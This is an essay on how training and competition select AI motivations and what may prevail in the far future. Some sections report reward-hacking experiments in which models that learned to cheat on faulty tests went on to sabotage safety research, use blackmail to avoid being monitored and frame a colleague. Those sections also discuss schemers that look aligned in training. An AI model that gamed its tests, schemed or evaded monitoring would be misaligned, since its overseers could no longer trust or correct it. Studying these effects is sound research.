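If the discount factor γ is 0.5, a reward of 1 now gives a return of 1, and a reward of 1.5 at the next step gives a return of 0.75. A system that pursues the return on each action would take the first reward, while one that pursues total reward over the whole task would wait for the second. On tasks with a single reward at the end, as is standard for language models, the two systems would behave alike.

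Mallen points out that any of the motivations in the table could lead a model to cheat on its tests, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to conclude from the cheating that the model seeks reward. A system that does seek reward might look for new ways to get it as its abilities grow. One that has only acquired a habit of writing expected answers into its code is less likely to try something unfamiliar.

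### Choosing among motivations that fit equally well

When several motivations make a behaviour equally likely, observing that behaviour doesn't change their relative probabilities. Those still depend on the priors, meaning how likely each motivation was to arise. The table applies this to invented priors for a coding model. The last column shows the probabilities after developers have offered the model full control of its own reward in an isolated environment and it has left the reward alone. The calculation assumes that a model with local drives would leave the reward alone 90% of the time, a reward-seeker 20% and a schemer 95%.

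| Motivation | Prior | After it does well in training | After it leaves its reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local drives | 50% | 50% | 64% |
| Reward | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Long-term goal | 20% | 20% | 27% |

The test is strong evidence against reward-seeking but slight evidence for scheming. Redwood Research warns that, similarly, developers who remove every model that visibly seeks reward during training may end up with one that seeks influence or schemes, because such models are harder to notice.

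Nobody has measured the real priors, so people argue about them indirectly. A single goal that applies to every task is simple, and training on any of the tasks can strengthen it. Both points favour reward-seekers and schemers over a kludge. But a schemer has to keep checking whether doing well in training still serves its long-term goal. If the answer is always yes, that reasoning never affects its behaviour in training and may fade, leaving a system that just seeks to do well in training.

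The argument from simplicity is weaker than it looks, because a model with the general goal of doing well still has to learn what doing well means in law, chess and programming. If that is most of what it has to learn, the shared goal saves little learning, and a collection of separate habits may be almost as easy to learn.

Pretraining also affects which motivations we should expect a model to develop. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, from human writing. A model can understand honesty without caring about it, but motivations may be more likely to form around concepts it already has. Natural selection gave animals no comparable understanding of genetic fitness.

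Mallen acknowledges that the behavioural selection model leaves out a system's own reflection on what it wants, which may be the most important influence. He also expects AI motivations to change after release as systems gain better memory and communicate more, much as culture has shaped human motives. The model is therefore most useful for systems that don't yet reflect, remember or communicate much.

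### When a model learns to cheat

Experiments on "reward hacking", in which a model earns reward through a loophole instead of doing the task, provide some evidence about what training on a criterion produces. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging safety research. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the general result with a public model, Llama 3.3 70B.

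They gave the model 103 programming problems whose tests contained wrong answers, so a correct program would fail. The instructions hinted at loopholes, such as ending the program before any test ran. After 24 training steps, models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. The researchers then looked for other misbehaviour in three ways:

- An automated auditor put each model through 101 scenarios, which another AI model scored on eight kinds of misbehaviour.
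- In a second test, the model could use blackmail to stop a company from introducing a system that would monitor it.
- In a third, a trading assistant could expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking the law.

The researchers averaged the resulting ten measures into one score per training run, with higher scores for worse behaviour. They trained some models with an "inoculation prompt" that included the statement "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". They first trained others on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults.

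| Training | Cheats on programming tasks | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Loopholes closed | No | Low |
| Loopholes open | Almost always | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Loopholes open, with inoculation prompt | Yes | About as low as in models that never learned to cheat |
| Synthetic documents, then loopholes open | Almost always | 0.37 to 0.55 |

In the last three rows, the criterion and the cheating were the same, but the models behaved very differently elsewhere. A sentence in the prompt accounted for much of this difference. An observer who knew only that these models had learned to pass faulty tests could not have predicted which would be more likely to frame a colleague.

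The models that read the documents spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended it in debate, yet every one of them misbehaved more than every model that had not read them. With five runs in one group and four in the other, the chance of this result would be 1 in 126 if the documents had no effect. The models that read the documents already did worse on the blackmail test before they learned to cheat, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out. A model's stated views on cheating are therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat will affect it.

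Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents failed because they had to override the model's existing association between cheating and bad character. In another experiment, they used documents to link reward hacking to particular ethical positions, and models that learned to cheat then adopted those positions. This looks like the effect of a prior, since training on the same criterion brought out whatever the model already associated with the behaviour that earned reward.

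The results don't fit neatly into the table of motivations. Framing a colleague brought the model no reward in the test, and a habit of exploiting faulty programs doesn't explain it either. The model may instead have learned to act the way its training text portrays AIs that cheat. This is a conjecture, since the experiment measured behaviour and not motives.

Caution is also warranted because the study used one fairly old model, artificial scenarios and an AI scorer. Jose and Stastny also note that Golechha and colleagues, who tested other models in 2026, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts. The spread of cheating itself has more support, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that reward hacking learned in one setting carries over to unfamiliar ones.

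### What a known criterion rules out

A selection criterion does limit how a system can behave in the situations where developers applied it. Suppose an agent passes a share *S* of its final training tests, and a certain kind of situation makes up a share *q* of them. Failures in that situation can't outnumber failures overall, so the agent's failure rate there is at most:

$$\frac{1-S}{q}$$

If the agent passes 99% of the tests, it fails at most 2% of the time in a situation that makes up half of them, and at most 10% of the time in one that makes up a tenth. In a situation that makes up 1% or less, it could fail every time. The score rules out any goal that would have made the agent fail often in common situations. It is weak evidence about goals that affect behaviour only in rare situations, and no evidence about how the agent would behave in situations that never came up.

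The limit also applies only to what the tests measure. In Jose and Stastny's programming tasks, a cheat counted as a pass, so a system could get a perfect score without solving any problems. Harris's result that selection can favour programs that deceive their evaluators has the same limitation, since it predicts how the programs will behave but not whether they want to deceive anyone.

To learn more about an agent's goal, developers have to test it in situations where things that went together in training no longer do. For a coding agent, they could set tasks in which the only way to pass a faulty test is to write a program the user doesn't want. An agent that reports the fault and accepts the lower score is probably not pursuing reward in that situation. But if developers then reward agents for reporting faults, an agent that seeks reward will report them too, and developers will no longer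 be able to use these tasks to distinguish it from one that doesn't.

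## What is said to win over the very long run

Developers can test today's agents but not their descendants a thousand generations from now. Several writers on the far future think we can still predict something about those descendants, because competition will leave only the ones with a particular strength. The writers disagree about which strength. The main candidates are intelligence, productivity, military and economic power, and speed of expansion into space.

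### How a small advantage grows

All these predictions rely on compounding. Suppose two groups of AI-run companies start with equal wealth, and one grows 1% more than the other in every period. After 100 periods, the faster group is 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as rich as the slower one and owns 73% of their combined wealth.

The table gives the faster group's share. In the last column, companies with 1% of each group's wealth switch to the other group's way of doing business each period.

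| Periods | 1% advantage | 0.1% advantage | 1% advantage, with switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% | 50.2% | 52.2% |
| 100 | 73.0% | 52.5% | 60.3% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 73.1% | 61.5% |

A small advantage decides the long run only under certain conditions:

- There are enough rounds. After ten, even the 1% advantage has hardly mattered.
- The differences last. If the slower group can imitate whatever makes the other one faster, the advantage disappears.
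- Descendants inherit the differences. With switching, the faster group never gets beyond about 62%.
- Nobody can stop the competition. If both groups agree to grow no faster than the slower one does, and can enforce the agreement, each keeps 50%.

A limit on growth doesn't reverse earlier gains, so if the groups adopt it after 100 periods, the shares stay at 73% and 27%. If the faster group can secretly keep a tenth of its advantage, the limit only delays the result, and that group reaches 73% after 1,000 periods instead of 100.

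### Intelligence

In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, Steven Dick (2003) asked what kind of minds we should expect elsewhere in the universe. He estimated that a civilisation could by now be at most 1.7 to 8 billion years old. Since culture changes much faster than biology, he expected civilisations to replace biological minds with AI within about a thousand years of inventing computers. If the biological stage lasts a thousand years and the AI stage a billion, only about one civilisation in a million is biological at any given time.

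That figure depends heavily on how long civilisations survive. If they all died out after 2,000 years, about half of those in existence would be biological.

Dick expects AI to take over because of what he calls the Intelligence Principle. It holds that cultures evolve mainly by preserving and adding to what they know and by becoming more intelligent, and that they will raise their intelligence as far as they can. He gives several arguments for this, which need different kinds of evidence.

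Sometimes he treats intelligence as a trait that selection favours. He argues that *Homo sapiens* outcompeted other hominids because of it, and that a society endangers itself if it passes up the chance to become more intelligent. At other times he treats intelligence as something agents want. People try to increase their knowledge to gain an advantage, and he expects AI civilisations to be "driven by the improvement of knowledge and intelligence". He admits that no theory of cultural evolution is widely accepted, so he extrapolates from current trends.

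If intelligence is a selected trait, it has to add more to its holders' spread than it takes away. Suppose a more intelligent design earns 10% more than its rival but spends 15% of its income on the extra thinking. It has only 93.5% as much left for making copies, so it becomes less common. Careful prompts declined for this reason in the market where Pilgrim and colleagues charged for tokens. Dick himself says that the capacity of the human brain has not changed in 100,000 years, although intelligence was presumably useful throughout. His answer would be that knowledge came to improve through culture instead, but that makes it harder to claim that selection always increases intelligence.

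As a claim about motives, the principle has a problem, because selection for a trait doesn't make anyone want it. An AI civilisation might value intelligence only as a means to expansion, and stop increasing it once more intelligence no longer helped. Dick predicts that AI civilisations would constantly try to learn about younger cultures like ours. That follows if they love knowledge for its own sake, but not if they only needed it to get where they are.

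An upward trend is evidence that intelligence has been rising, but it doesn't explain why the rise should continue. Either selection or motives would have to explain that, and Dick doesn't settle which.

### Productivity and reproduction

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes a future in which digital minds do most of the work and make most of the decisions. They can easily copy and modify themselves, so competition could quickly make them better at their jobs. They might concentrate for longer, care more about work and lose traits that don't help, as whales lost their feet. In an extreme case taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they would lose conscious experience if it gave them no economic advantage.

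The extreme case requires consciousness to be a separate part of the mind that uses extra resources, so that a mind without it could do the same work with fewer. Nobody knows whether that is true. If consciousness comes with some useful ability, selection for that ability would also preserve consciousness.

Even if the minds stay conscious, we can't infer from their productivity what their lives are like. Assadi mentions that a digital mind might work harder because it enjoys the work more or because it is more afraid of underperforming. An employer who measures only output would have no reason to prefer one motive to the other.

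For the most productive minds to win, their productivity also has to lead to copying. One digital mind might earn 10 units a day and spend half of them on copies of itself, while another earns 8 and spends them all. If the minds pay for their own copies (ecosystem selection), the less productive one spreads faster, because it spends 8 units a day on copies and the other spends 5. If employers decide which minds to copy (breeder selection), the more productive one probably spreads faster. Under ecosystem selection, the winner is whatever turns the most income into copies, which may not be the best worker. The prediction that work will crowd out everything else is therefore more plausible under breeder selection.

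Assadi also gives a reason to expect harsher competition than today's. People in rich countries can afford things that bring no competitive advantage. But if a given stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, wealth per person must eventually stop growing, while the population may keep growing until everyone is close to subsistence. A digital population could reach that point quickly, because copying a program takes far less time than raising a child. It would not reach it if the population, or someone with power over it, limited the number of copies.

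### Military and economic strength

The political scientist Allan Dafoe thinks economic and military competition constrains which technologies and social arrangements can last, an idea he calls "military–economic adaptationism". A society can choose its way of life freely for a while, but if its choice makes it poorer or weaker than its neighbours, it may have to imitate them or give way to them.

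Agriculture is Assadi's main historical example. Farming produced more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farmers could support larger populations. When the two groups fought over land, the farmers tended to win, and over thousands of years hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. Most people would probably not have chosen farming for humanity if they had been able to decide together, but they had no way to do so.

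The spread of farming is better evidence than a thought experiment because the competition actually took place, over a long period and across most of the world. It also met the conditions for a small advantage to decide the outcome, since nobody could have prevented farming everywhere and children usually grew up to live as their parents did.

Modern history fits less well. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and he thinks relaxing the restrictions could make those countries more competitive. Some constitutions and religious practices have also lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. Citing Dafoe, he suggests this may be because technology now changes too quickly for the best-adapted institutions to take over before conditions change again. In the example of the two groups of companies,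 a 1% advantage that lasts 50 periods raises the faster group's share to 62%. If the other group then has the advantage for 50 periods, both groups return to their original shares.

Selection by military and economic strength would therefore have more effect if technological progress slowed. It might also explain more about the past ten thousand years than about the next ten. Dafoe similarly thinks people's choices can explain the course of technology at one scale while competition explains it at another.

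Another difficulty is that a country can be strong militarily but weak economically, or the reverse. According to Assadi, North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and its artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. Ranking the two countries by wealth would not explain why South Korea hasn't absorbed North Korea.

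### Speed of expansion

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) worked out what competition would favour among colonists spreading between the stars. In his model, a colony at one star builds up resources and launches "seeds", small craft that start new colonies elsewhere. Most seeds are lost on the way. The first seed to reach an empty star keeps it, because nobody can enforce property rights in places that no one has reached.

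Let *x* be the distance between one colony and the next, and *T* the time from the founding of one to the founding of the other. Colonists at the frontier then have to solve this problem:

$$\max\ \frac{x}{T}\qquad\text{such that}\qquad \frac{R}{C\,A}\ge 1$$

*R* is the amount of resources the colony can put into seeds, *C* is the amount each seed needs, and *A* is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive on average. To meet the condition, each colony must found at least one more, or the lineage will die out. Among lineages that meet it, the fastest stays in front.

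The following numbers are invented for illustration. Stars are 10 light years apart, seeds take 20 years to cross the gap, and one in 1,000 survives. A new colony has the resources to build one seed, and those resources double every five years.

| Years before launch | Seeds launched | Average number that survive | Years per 10 light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 512 | 0.5 | 65 |
| 50 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 70 |
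| 55 | 2,048 | 2.0 | 75 |

Colonists who wait 45 years before each jump move fastest but soon die out. Those who wait 55 years double their number of colonies with every jump. But after 1,000 light years, they arrive 500 years later than those who wait 50, and find the stars already taken. Leaving more descendants therefore doesn't help at the frontier if they arrive late.

Colonists who want to do anything besides expand also fall behind. If they spend enough on their own comfort that resources double every six years instead of five, they need 60 years instead of 50 to build enough seeds. After 1,000 light years, they are 1,000 years behind colonists who only expand.

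Hanson also finds that the seeds should be very tough. If the risk of destruction is the same for every light year, a seed that can penetrate twice as far has a chance of surviving a given trip equal to the square root of an ordinary seed's chance. If an ordinary seed's chance is one in a trillion, a million of the tougher seeds would produce as many survivors on average as a trillion ordinary ones.

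Hanson assumes that colonists start out with different values, or that their values change, and that each colony is free to act on its own. The expansion must also continue long enough for selection to take effect. *Space races* points out that his colonists travel short distances and so go through many generations, whereas colonists who made much longer jumps would go through few. Covering 10,000 light years takes 1,000 jumps of 10 light years but only 10 jumps of 1,000. If one type of colonist gained 1% on another in each generation, its relative numbers would be multiplied by about 21,000 over the short jumps, but by only 1.1 over the long ones.

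The argument is weakest on the colonists who fall behind. Most of the colonised volume will eventually be far from the frontier, so these colonists matter more than the leaders to what the universe becomes. Hanson supposes that they keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry to catch up, leaving behind any resources that are slow to exploit. But selection at the frontier no longer acts on them, so descendants who preferred to stay and use those resources could multiply.

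Wei Dai raised a related objection on a mailing list in 1998, suggesting that the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long but said that someone would need to build a model to find out. Another correspondent suggested that mutations would turn some colonists into squatters. Hanson found this plausible, but he had not modelled it and was unsure how much such colonists would mutate.

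His paper does allow for slower waves of colonists who would use what the first wave left. A second wave that started from the same point and travelled at less than 79% of the first wave's speed would have reached less than half the volume the first wave had, since volume grows with the cube of distance. But the slower colonists could prevail in the end within the volume they had reached.

Astronomy doesn't yet help decide the matter. One survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars found that surrounding matter blocked less than 1% of each star's light, so nobody seems to be collecting much of it. Hanson argues that a wave could still have passed through, because collecting starlight might take too long to interest colonists in a hurry. He acknowledges that the finding is equally compatible with no such wave ever having started.

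### Whether good values can keep up

The four accounts share the worry that whatever wins may have no use for the things people care about. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) tries to identify the hardest version of this problem, concentrating on ways good values might be at an inherent disadvantage against "locust-like" ones, whose holders care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. According to a summary posted with the talk, good values could face this disadvantage even if developers had learned to give AI systems exactly the values they intended and the economy no longer needed human labour.

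A well-known reply, which Assadi traces to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman, is that agents with good values can see that spending resources now would leave them with less later. They can compete as hard as anyone else and start living by their values once they are safe from rivals. A civilisation that wanted to fill its stars with happy people could first claim as many stars as possible. From the outside it would look just like the locusts until the race was over, so selection would not favour one over the other.

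The reply works best for values that a civilisation can act on later. It can postpone building beautiful cities, but refusing to make its workers suffer slows its growth throughout the race. If it grows 1% less per period, it will have 27% of the resources after 100 periods, compared with the locusts' 73%. A good deal of value survives if the race ends then, but almost none does if it continues for 1,000 periods.

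Patient agents also have to copy their values faithfully for as long as they expand. A civilisation that spends a million years expanding as fast as it can might come to value expansion for its own sake, particularly if its most enthusiastic expanders gain influence along the way. It also has to be able to defend what it has gained when it slows down.

People who accept much of this reasoning can still disagree about how bad the outcome would be. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that letting locusts compete without restraint would lose about 20% of the future's expected value, and thought serious countermeasures would be needed if defenders did not have a large enough advantage in space. The estimate is a personal judgement, but it raises the question of how much harder it is to seize a star system than to hold one, which engineers could study.

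### What could stop the competition

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He identifies three things that could prevent such a future.

A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but have bad long-term effects. Assadi sees a trend towards larger political units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to empires and superpowers, but notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. A future world government would also have to last, because if it ruled for a million years and then broke up, competition could still shape most of the time that remained.

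Separate powers could also restrain themselves by agreement. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing by limiting licences, dividing the sea into numbered spots and drawing lots for them. Each fisher moved one spot along every day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. The fishers monitored one another, so the state did not need to.

Assadi is not convinced that AI systems will be much better at this than we are. Some people expect them to be, because they could show each other their code to prove that they will keep their promises. But today's neural networks may be as hard for AI systems to read as our brains are for us, and even ordinary code can hide a trick. In a 2015 contest based on nuclear disarmament, participants had to write a weapons-inspection program that looked trustworthy to expert judges but wasn't. The winning program could wrongly identify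 an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could have used it to take credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

Finally, defence might become so much easier than attack that groups could ignore their competitors. Before sailors could cross oceans reliably, hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life because no farmers could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will similarly isolate groups of galaxies from one another.

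If competition is bound to determine the future unless at least one of these conditions holds, we can calculate a minimum probability for an evolutionary future:

$$P(\text{evolutionary})\ \ge\ P(\text{no government})\times P(\text{no agreement})\times P(\text{no defence})$$

Each probability after the first is conditional on the previous safeguards having failed. Someone who gives each safeguard a 30% chance of working gets a 34% chance (0.7³) that all three fail. To get below 1%, they would have to give each safeguard more than about a 78% chance. Assadi adds that these figures apply only if humanity doesn't go extinct or lose power to uncontrolled AI first. If there is a 20% chance that one of those happens, the 34% falls to 27%.

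The calculation depends on the claim that competition will win if all three safeguards fail. Selection would have little effect if, for example, competitors had no lasting differences, or if they all converged on the same values, which Assadi considers possible. In those cases the formula would overstate the minimum.

### When the first choice decides

Hanson (2008) says in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the character of future colonists depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. On a frontier, that period may be short. In the 1998 exchange, Hanson explained that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead of the main wave rise roughly exponentially with their lead. Anyone who wants to control the expansion would therefore have to start before the first ships leave, or travel with them. Rulers who understood this might prefer not to let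 anyone go. In *Earth: A Status Report*, Hanson suggests that a central government might hold back expansion to distant places because they would be hard to control.

A government strong enough to do this could replace selection between civilisations with its own decisions, but competition might continue within it. Hanson sees a precedent in our forager ancestors. *The past and future of good and evil* describes how they enforced norms against dangerous competition, yet evolved mostly through selection for people who pretended to follow the norms while conspiring with their allies. A worldwide limit on growth could likewise favour AI systems that are good at hiding how fast they grow.

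Assadi lists several reasons why AI could also make goals last far longer than human institutions have. AI systems need not age or die, so no new generation has to take over with different opinions. Error correction can keep an exact record of complicated values, and if a system's goals drift, someone can restore an earlier version. If people chose the goals of the AI systems that govern and enforce the law, that choice might determine what happens for as long as those systems remain in charge.

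The copying would have to be extremely accurate. If each transfer of a system's goals has a one in 1,000 chance of changing them, only 37% of lineages will still have the original goals after 1,000 transfers. If the chance is one in a million, 99.9% will. But even a much lower error rate may not be enough in a very large population. Among a trillion copies, an error rate of one in a billion produces about 1,000 changed systems in every generation. If one of them spreads faster than the rest and nobody removes it, it could take over.

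Accurate copying does not by itself end selection, because it preserves the differences that selection acts on. Suppose two companies each build an AI civilisation that copies its goals perfectly. If one civilisation's goals let it grow 1% faster per period, it will have more than 99.9% of the resources after 1,000 periods. It will still have the goals its makers chose, but competition will have determined which makers' choice survived. The initial choice would settle the outcome only if both civilisations started with the same goals, or if one of them, or an agreement between them, stopped the race.

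## Explanations that do not rest on competing copies

In a race between civilisations, the one that multiplies faster eventually owns nearly everything. But a technology can also become dominant because it had a lucky start or because its developers planned for it to. Like cultural attraction, these causes can produce a trend that looks like the result of selection. To tell these explanations apart, a modeller needs to know what to expect under each.

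### Path dependence

In markets with increasing returns, a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, where a track gauge is worth more if connecting lines use it too. The economist Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that small random events can lock such a market into a technology that isn't necessarily efficient. Buyers' expectations can make this worse, since people may adopt a technology just because they think it will win.

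Suppose an urn contains one ball for technology A and one for technology B, which is better. Each new buyer draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. A buyer who draws B twice adopts B and adds another B ball. A buyer who draws A twice adopts A and adds an A ball, but only half the time. In all other cases the buyer starts again. If there are $n_A$ balls for A and $n_B$ for B, the next buyer's chance of adopting A is:

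$$\frac{n_A^2}{n_A^2+2n_B^2}$$

The first buyer adopts A with a probability of one third. If the first buyer adopts A, the second does so with a probability of two thirds, and if both adopt it, the third does so with a probability of 82%. One technology always ends up with almost the whole market, and the first buyer's choice strongly influences which one.

| First buyer adopts | Chance of this | Chance that A then takes over |
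|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 58% |
| B | 67% | 1.4% |

Overall, the worse technology wins about 20% of the time. Arthur also found that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not undo the result. Once A has ten balls and B has one, the next buyer has a 2% chance of adopting B, and a subsidy that made B twice as attractive would raise that chance to only 4%.

This happens only if popularity is a strong advantage. If each buyer drew only one ball and still rejected A half the time, B would always take over eventually.

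A selection model can describe the urn by letting a technology's fitness depend on its market share. But a modeller who knew only that B was better would still predict the wrong winner in one market out of five. The best evidence of why a product won would come from several separate markets that started with the same products. If the same product won in all of them, its traits would probably be the reason. If different products won, and each had been ahead early on, path dependence would be more likely.

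*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) described a similar effect in computer science. A research idea wins the "hardware lottery" if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. For example, a method that needs half as many calculations as its rival will still take twice as long to run if existing chips do those calculations at a quarter of the speed.

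Most language models today are Transformers, a design that suits current chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that the industry may be neglecting text diffusion, an alternative that might be better in the long run but lacks efficient hardware. Nobody has established that it would be, but researchers could investigate by comparing how many calculations each design needs to reach the same quality and how long each takes on today's chips.

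### Deliberate design

Researchers can influence what hardware is available to them. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which also helps to create a market for those chips. Researchers who do this are acting on a forecast. According to the design explanation, developers try to maximise success by their own standards, and their aims, budgets and forecasts determine what they build, while selection only removes the failures.

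Suppose four companies' chatbots make mistakes in 8%, 10%, 12% and 30% of their answers. The worst one fails in the market, and the average falls from 15% to 10%. The other three companies then redesign their chatbots to make half as many mistakes, and the average falls to 5%. Selection among the original four could not have brought it below 8%.

*Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* (Hermida and Okasha, 2025) illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. The children in a class might all be good at music because each had intensive training, or because the school admitted only children who passed a difficult music exam. The training explains why these particular children are good at music, while the exam explains why the class contains them and not other children. Redesigning a chatbot is like training a child, and withdrawing one is like refusing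 a child admission.

The design explanation does not explain why developers have the aims and budgets they do. If investors fund companies whose products sell and abandon the others, selection among companies helps determine which aims get money. Design may therefore explain next year's models better than those of the next few decades. It also can't explain traits that nobody intended, such as a preference that passes unnoticed through training data.

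Timing can help separate design from selection by customers. If developers' aims caused a change, it should follow a change in their plans and appear in new models before anyone knows how well those models sell. If customers' choices caused it, models that already had the trait should gain users first. Breeder selection complicates the test because developers also choose among finished candidates before release, so an analyst would need records of the candidates they rejected.

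### Selection by survival alone

Some things that AI depends on rarely reproduce. A file format or a power grid may last for decades and leave no descendants. The biologist Ford Doolittle thinks selection can still act on such things, because some last longer than others.

He developed the idea to defend a version of the Gaia hypothesis, James Lovelock's proposal that life regulates conditions on Earth much as a body regulates its temperature. Most Darwinians rejected the hypothesis because the Earth has no offspring. One solution Doolittle (2025) proposes in *Darwinizing Gaia* is to add differences in survival to Lewontin's conditions. A thing's resemblance to its earlier self would then count as inheritance.

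Suppose there are 1,000 technical standards and nobody creates new ones. Half have a 95% chance of surviving each year, and the other half have a 90% chance.

| Years | Robust standards left | Fragile standards left | Robust share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 20 | 179 | 61 | 75% |
| 50 | 38 | 3 | 94% |

The average chance of survival rises towards 95% but can't exceed it. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* points out that selection without reproduction may only sort the variation present at the start. Doolittle's version avoids this limit by letting the survivors acquire changes that help them last, as a firm does when it builds up savings after a crisis.

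Another of Doolittle's proposals, with the slogan "it's the song, not the singer", may be more useful for AI. In an ecosystem, a chemical cycle can continue while different species take over its steps. Similarly, a software company might have one model write code, another look for faults and an engineer approve the result. If the company replaces both models every few months but keeps the procedure, the procedure outlasts them and influences which models come next, since they have to be good at its steps.

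Hermida and Okasha accept that survival alone can be a form of natural selection, but only in a population whose members differ. They add that this kind of selection can explain why a trait lasted, but not how it arose. If a population has only one member, we can't tell whether it survived because of a useful trait or through luck, just as one toss that lands heads doesn't tell us whether a coin is biased. We should therefore be sceptical of claims that selection by survival explains the features of a unique system such as the internet. The internet may have outlasted rival networks in its early years, but that can't explain features it acquired after those rivals had gone.

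Even in a population, the survival of larger things may be a side effect of selection on smaller ones. If grey squirrels drive red squirrels to extinction by finding food more efficiently, the grey species outlasts the red only because of competition between individual squirrels. Similarly, a company might outlast its rivals just because its chatbot is better. To show that the company's organisation helped it survive, a researcher would have to compare it with companies whose chatbots were equally good.

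### People and AI as one individual

The models and the engineer in the software company are replaceable parts of its procedure. Some biologists think people and AI could become much more dependent on each other, until selection acted on them as a unit.

This has happened before in the history of life. In a major transition in individuality, things that used to reproduce independently become parts of something larger that reproduces as a whole. The parts may be relatives, as when single cells evolved into multicellular organisms, or unrelated, as when two kinds of microbe combined to give rise to the complex cells of animals and plants. One of those microbes became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy and has lost most of its own genes.

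An outside structure can start the process before the partners have any tendency to reproduce together. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, calls this "ecological scaffolding" and describes an experiment:

1. Researchers filled 60 separate wells with equal numbers of red and green fluorescent bacteria. An even mixture looks yellow.
2. Every 48 hours, they discarded 30 of the communities and used each of the others to start two new ones.
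3. In one version, they kept the communities closest to yellow. In the other, they chose at random.

After 35 rounds of random choice, the green bacteria had taken over because they grew faster. Selection for yellow preserved the mixture, even though green bacteria still had the advantage within each well.

Rainey thinks a law could provide a similar structure for people and AI. It would require everyone to have an AI device and to copy its contents to the devices they gave their children. Each pair of person and device would then differ from other pairs, affect how many children the person had, and pass on traits from both the person and the device.

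The fitness of parts that can no longer reproduce alone is easy to misjudge. Suppose bacteria live in mats, each grown from a single cell. Mats of fast-growing cells reach 1,000 cells but soon collapse, and each founds 0.8 new mats on average. Mats of slow-growing cells reach only 400 cells, but each founds 1.2 on average. Within one mat's lifetime, the fast cells seem 2.5 times as fit. But after ten generations of mats, 100 fast mats have dwindled to about 11, while 100 slow mats have grown to about 619. Cell numbers have changed by the same factors, so the slow cells are fitter whether we count cells or mats.

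Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, show that, in general, parts and wholes must have the same fitness once the mixture of group sizes is stable and both are measured over the same period. The common idea that parts give up fitness for the good of the whole comes from measuring the parts over too short a time. Similarly, if an AI system could only run inside a particular kind of company, this month's number of copies would be misleading, because the system's long-run success would depend on how many such companies there were.

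In PNAS in September 2025, Rainey and Michael Hochberg imagined a looser form of integration, in which an AI system spreads throughout society's institutions and can't copy itself, but persists and probably modifies its own code in response to feedback. Bownds (2025) reproduces this passage in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* People might supply reproduction and energy while AI handles information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025).

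*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) argues that a persistent system of this kind would fall short of a full transition. It could influence which people had more children, but people and AI would not reproduce as a unit. To do so, AI would need its own lineages that became tied to people's, or parents would have to pass AI on to their children. Rainey calls a transition "autogenic" if the new part originates within the lineage that absorbs it. Such a transition would be easy to miss because the part would at first look like an ordinary product or tool.

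The family version would be extremely slow. If pairs with a certain trait left 10% more descendants than others, the trait would take about 48 generations, or 1,200 years, to spread from 1% to half of the population. Most of what a parent's device contained would also be out of date long before the children grew up.

Businesses could change much faster if they reproduced. Rainey suggests that a business could store its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system and copy that system to new sites, where it would recruit staff. The new businesses would resemble the old one, and the market could select among them. Staff who followed the AI system's routines would be more likely to keep their jobs.

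Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, because selection acting on the combined whole does not depend on which part came first. Hochberg is less worried, since past transitions led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. But that stability belonged to the whole, so it offers little reassurance about the parts. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that an evolutionary individual need not be a cognitive one. For example, a business that reproduced would not necessarily have a single mind or goal.

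Selection would still occur if people and AI became integrated, but forecasts based on AI systems alone would be unreliable. To test for integration, a business could give some new branches a copy of the parent branch's AI system and others an equally capable system from elsewhere. If the branches with the copied system resembled the parent more closely and did better, people and AI would be passing on something together that neither passed on alone.

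### AI as a cultural technology

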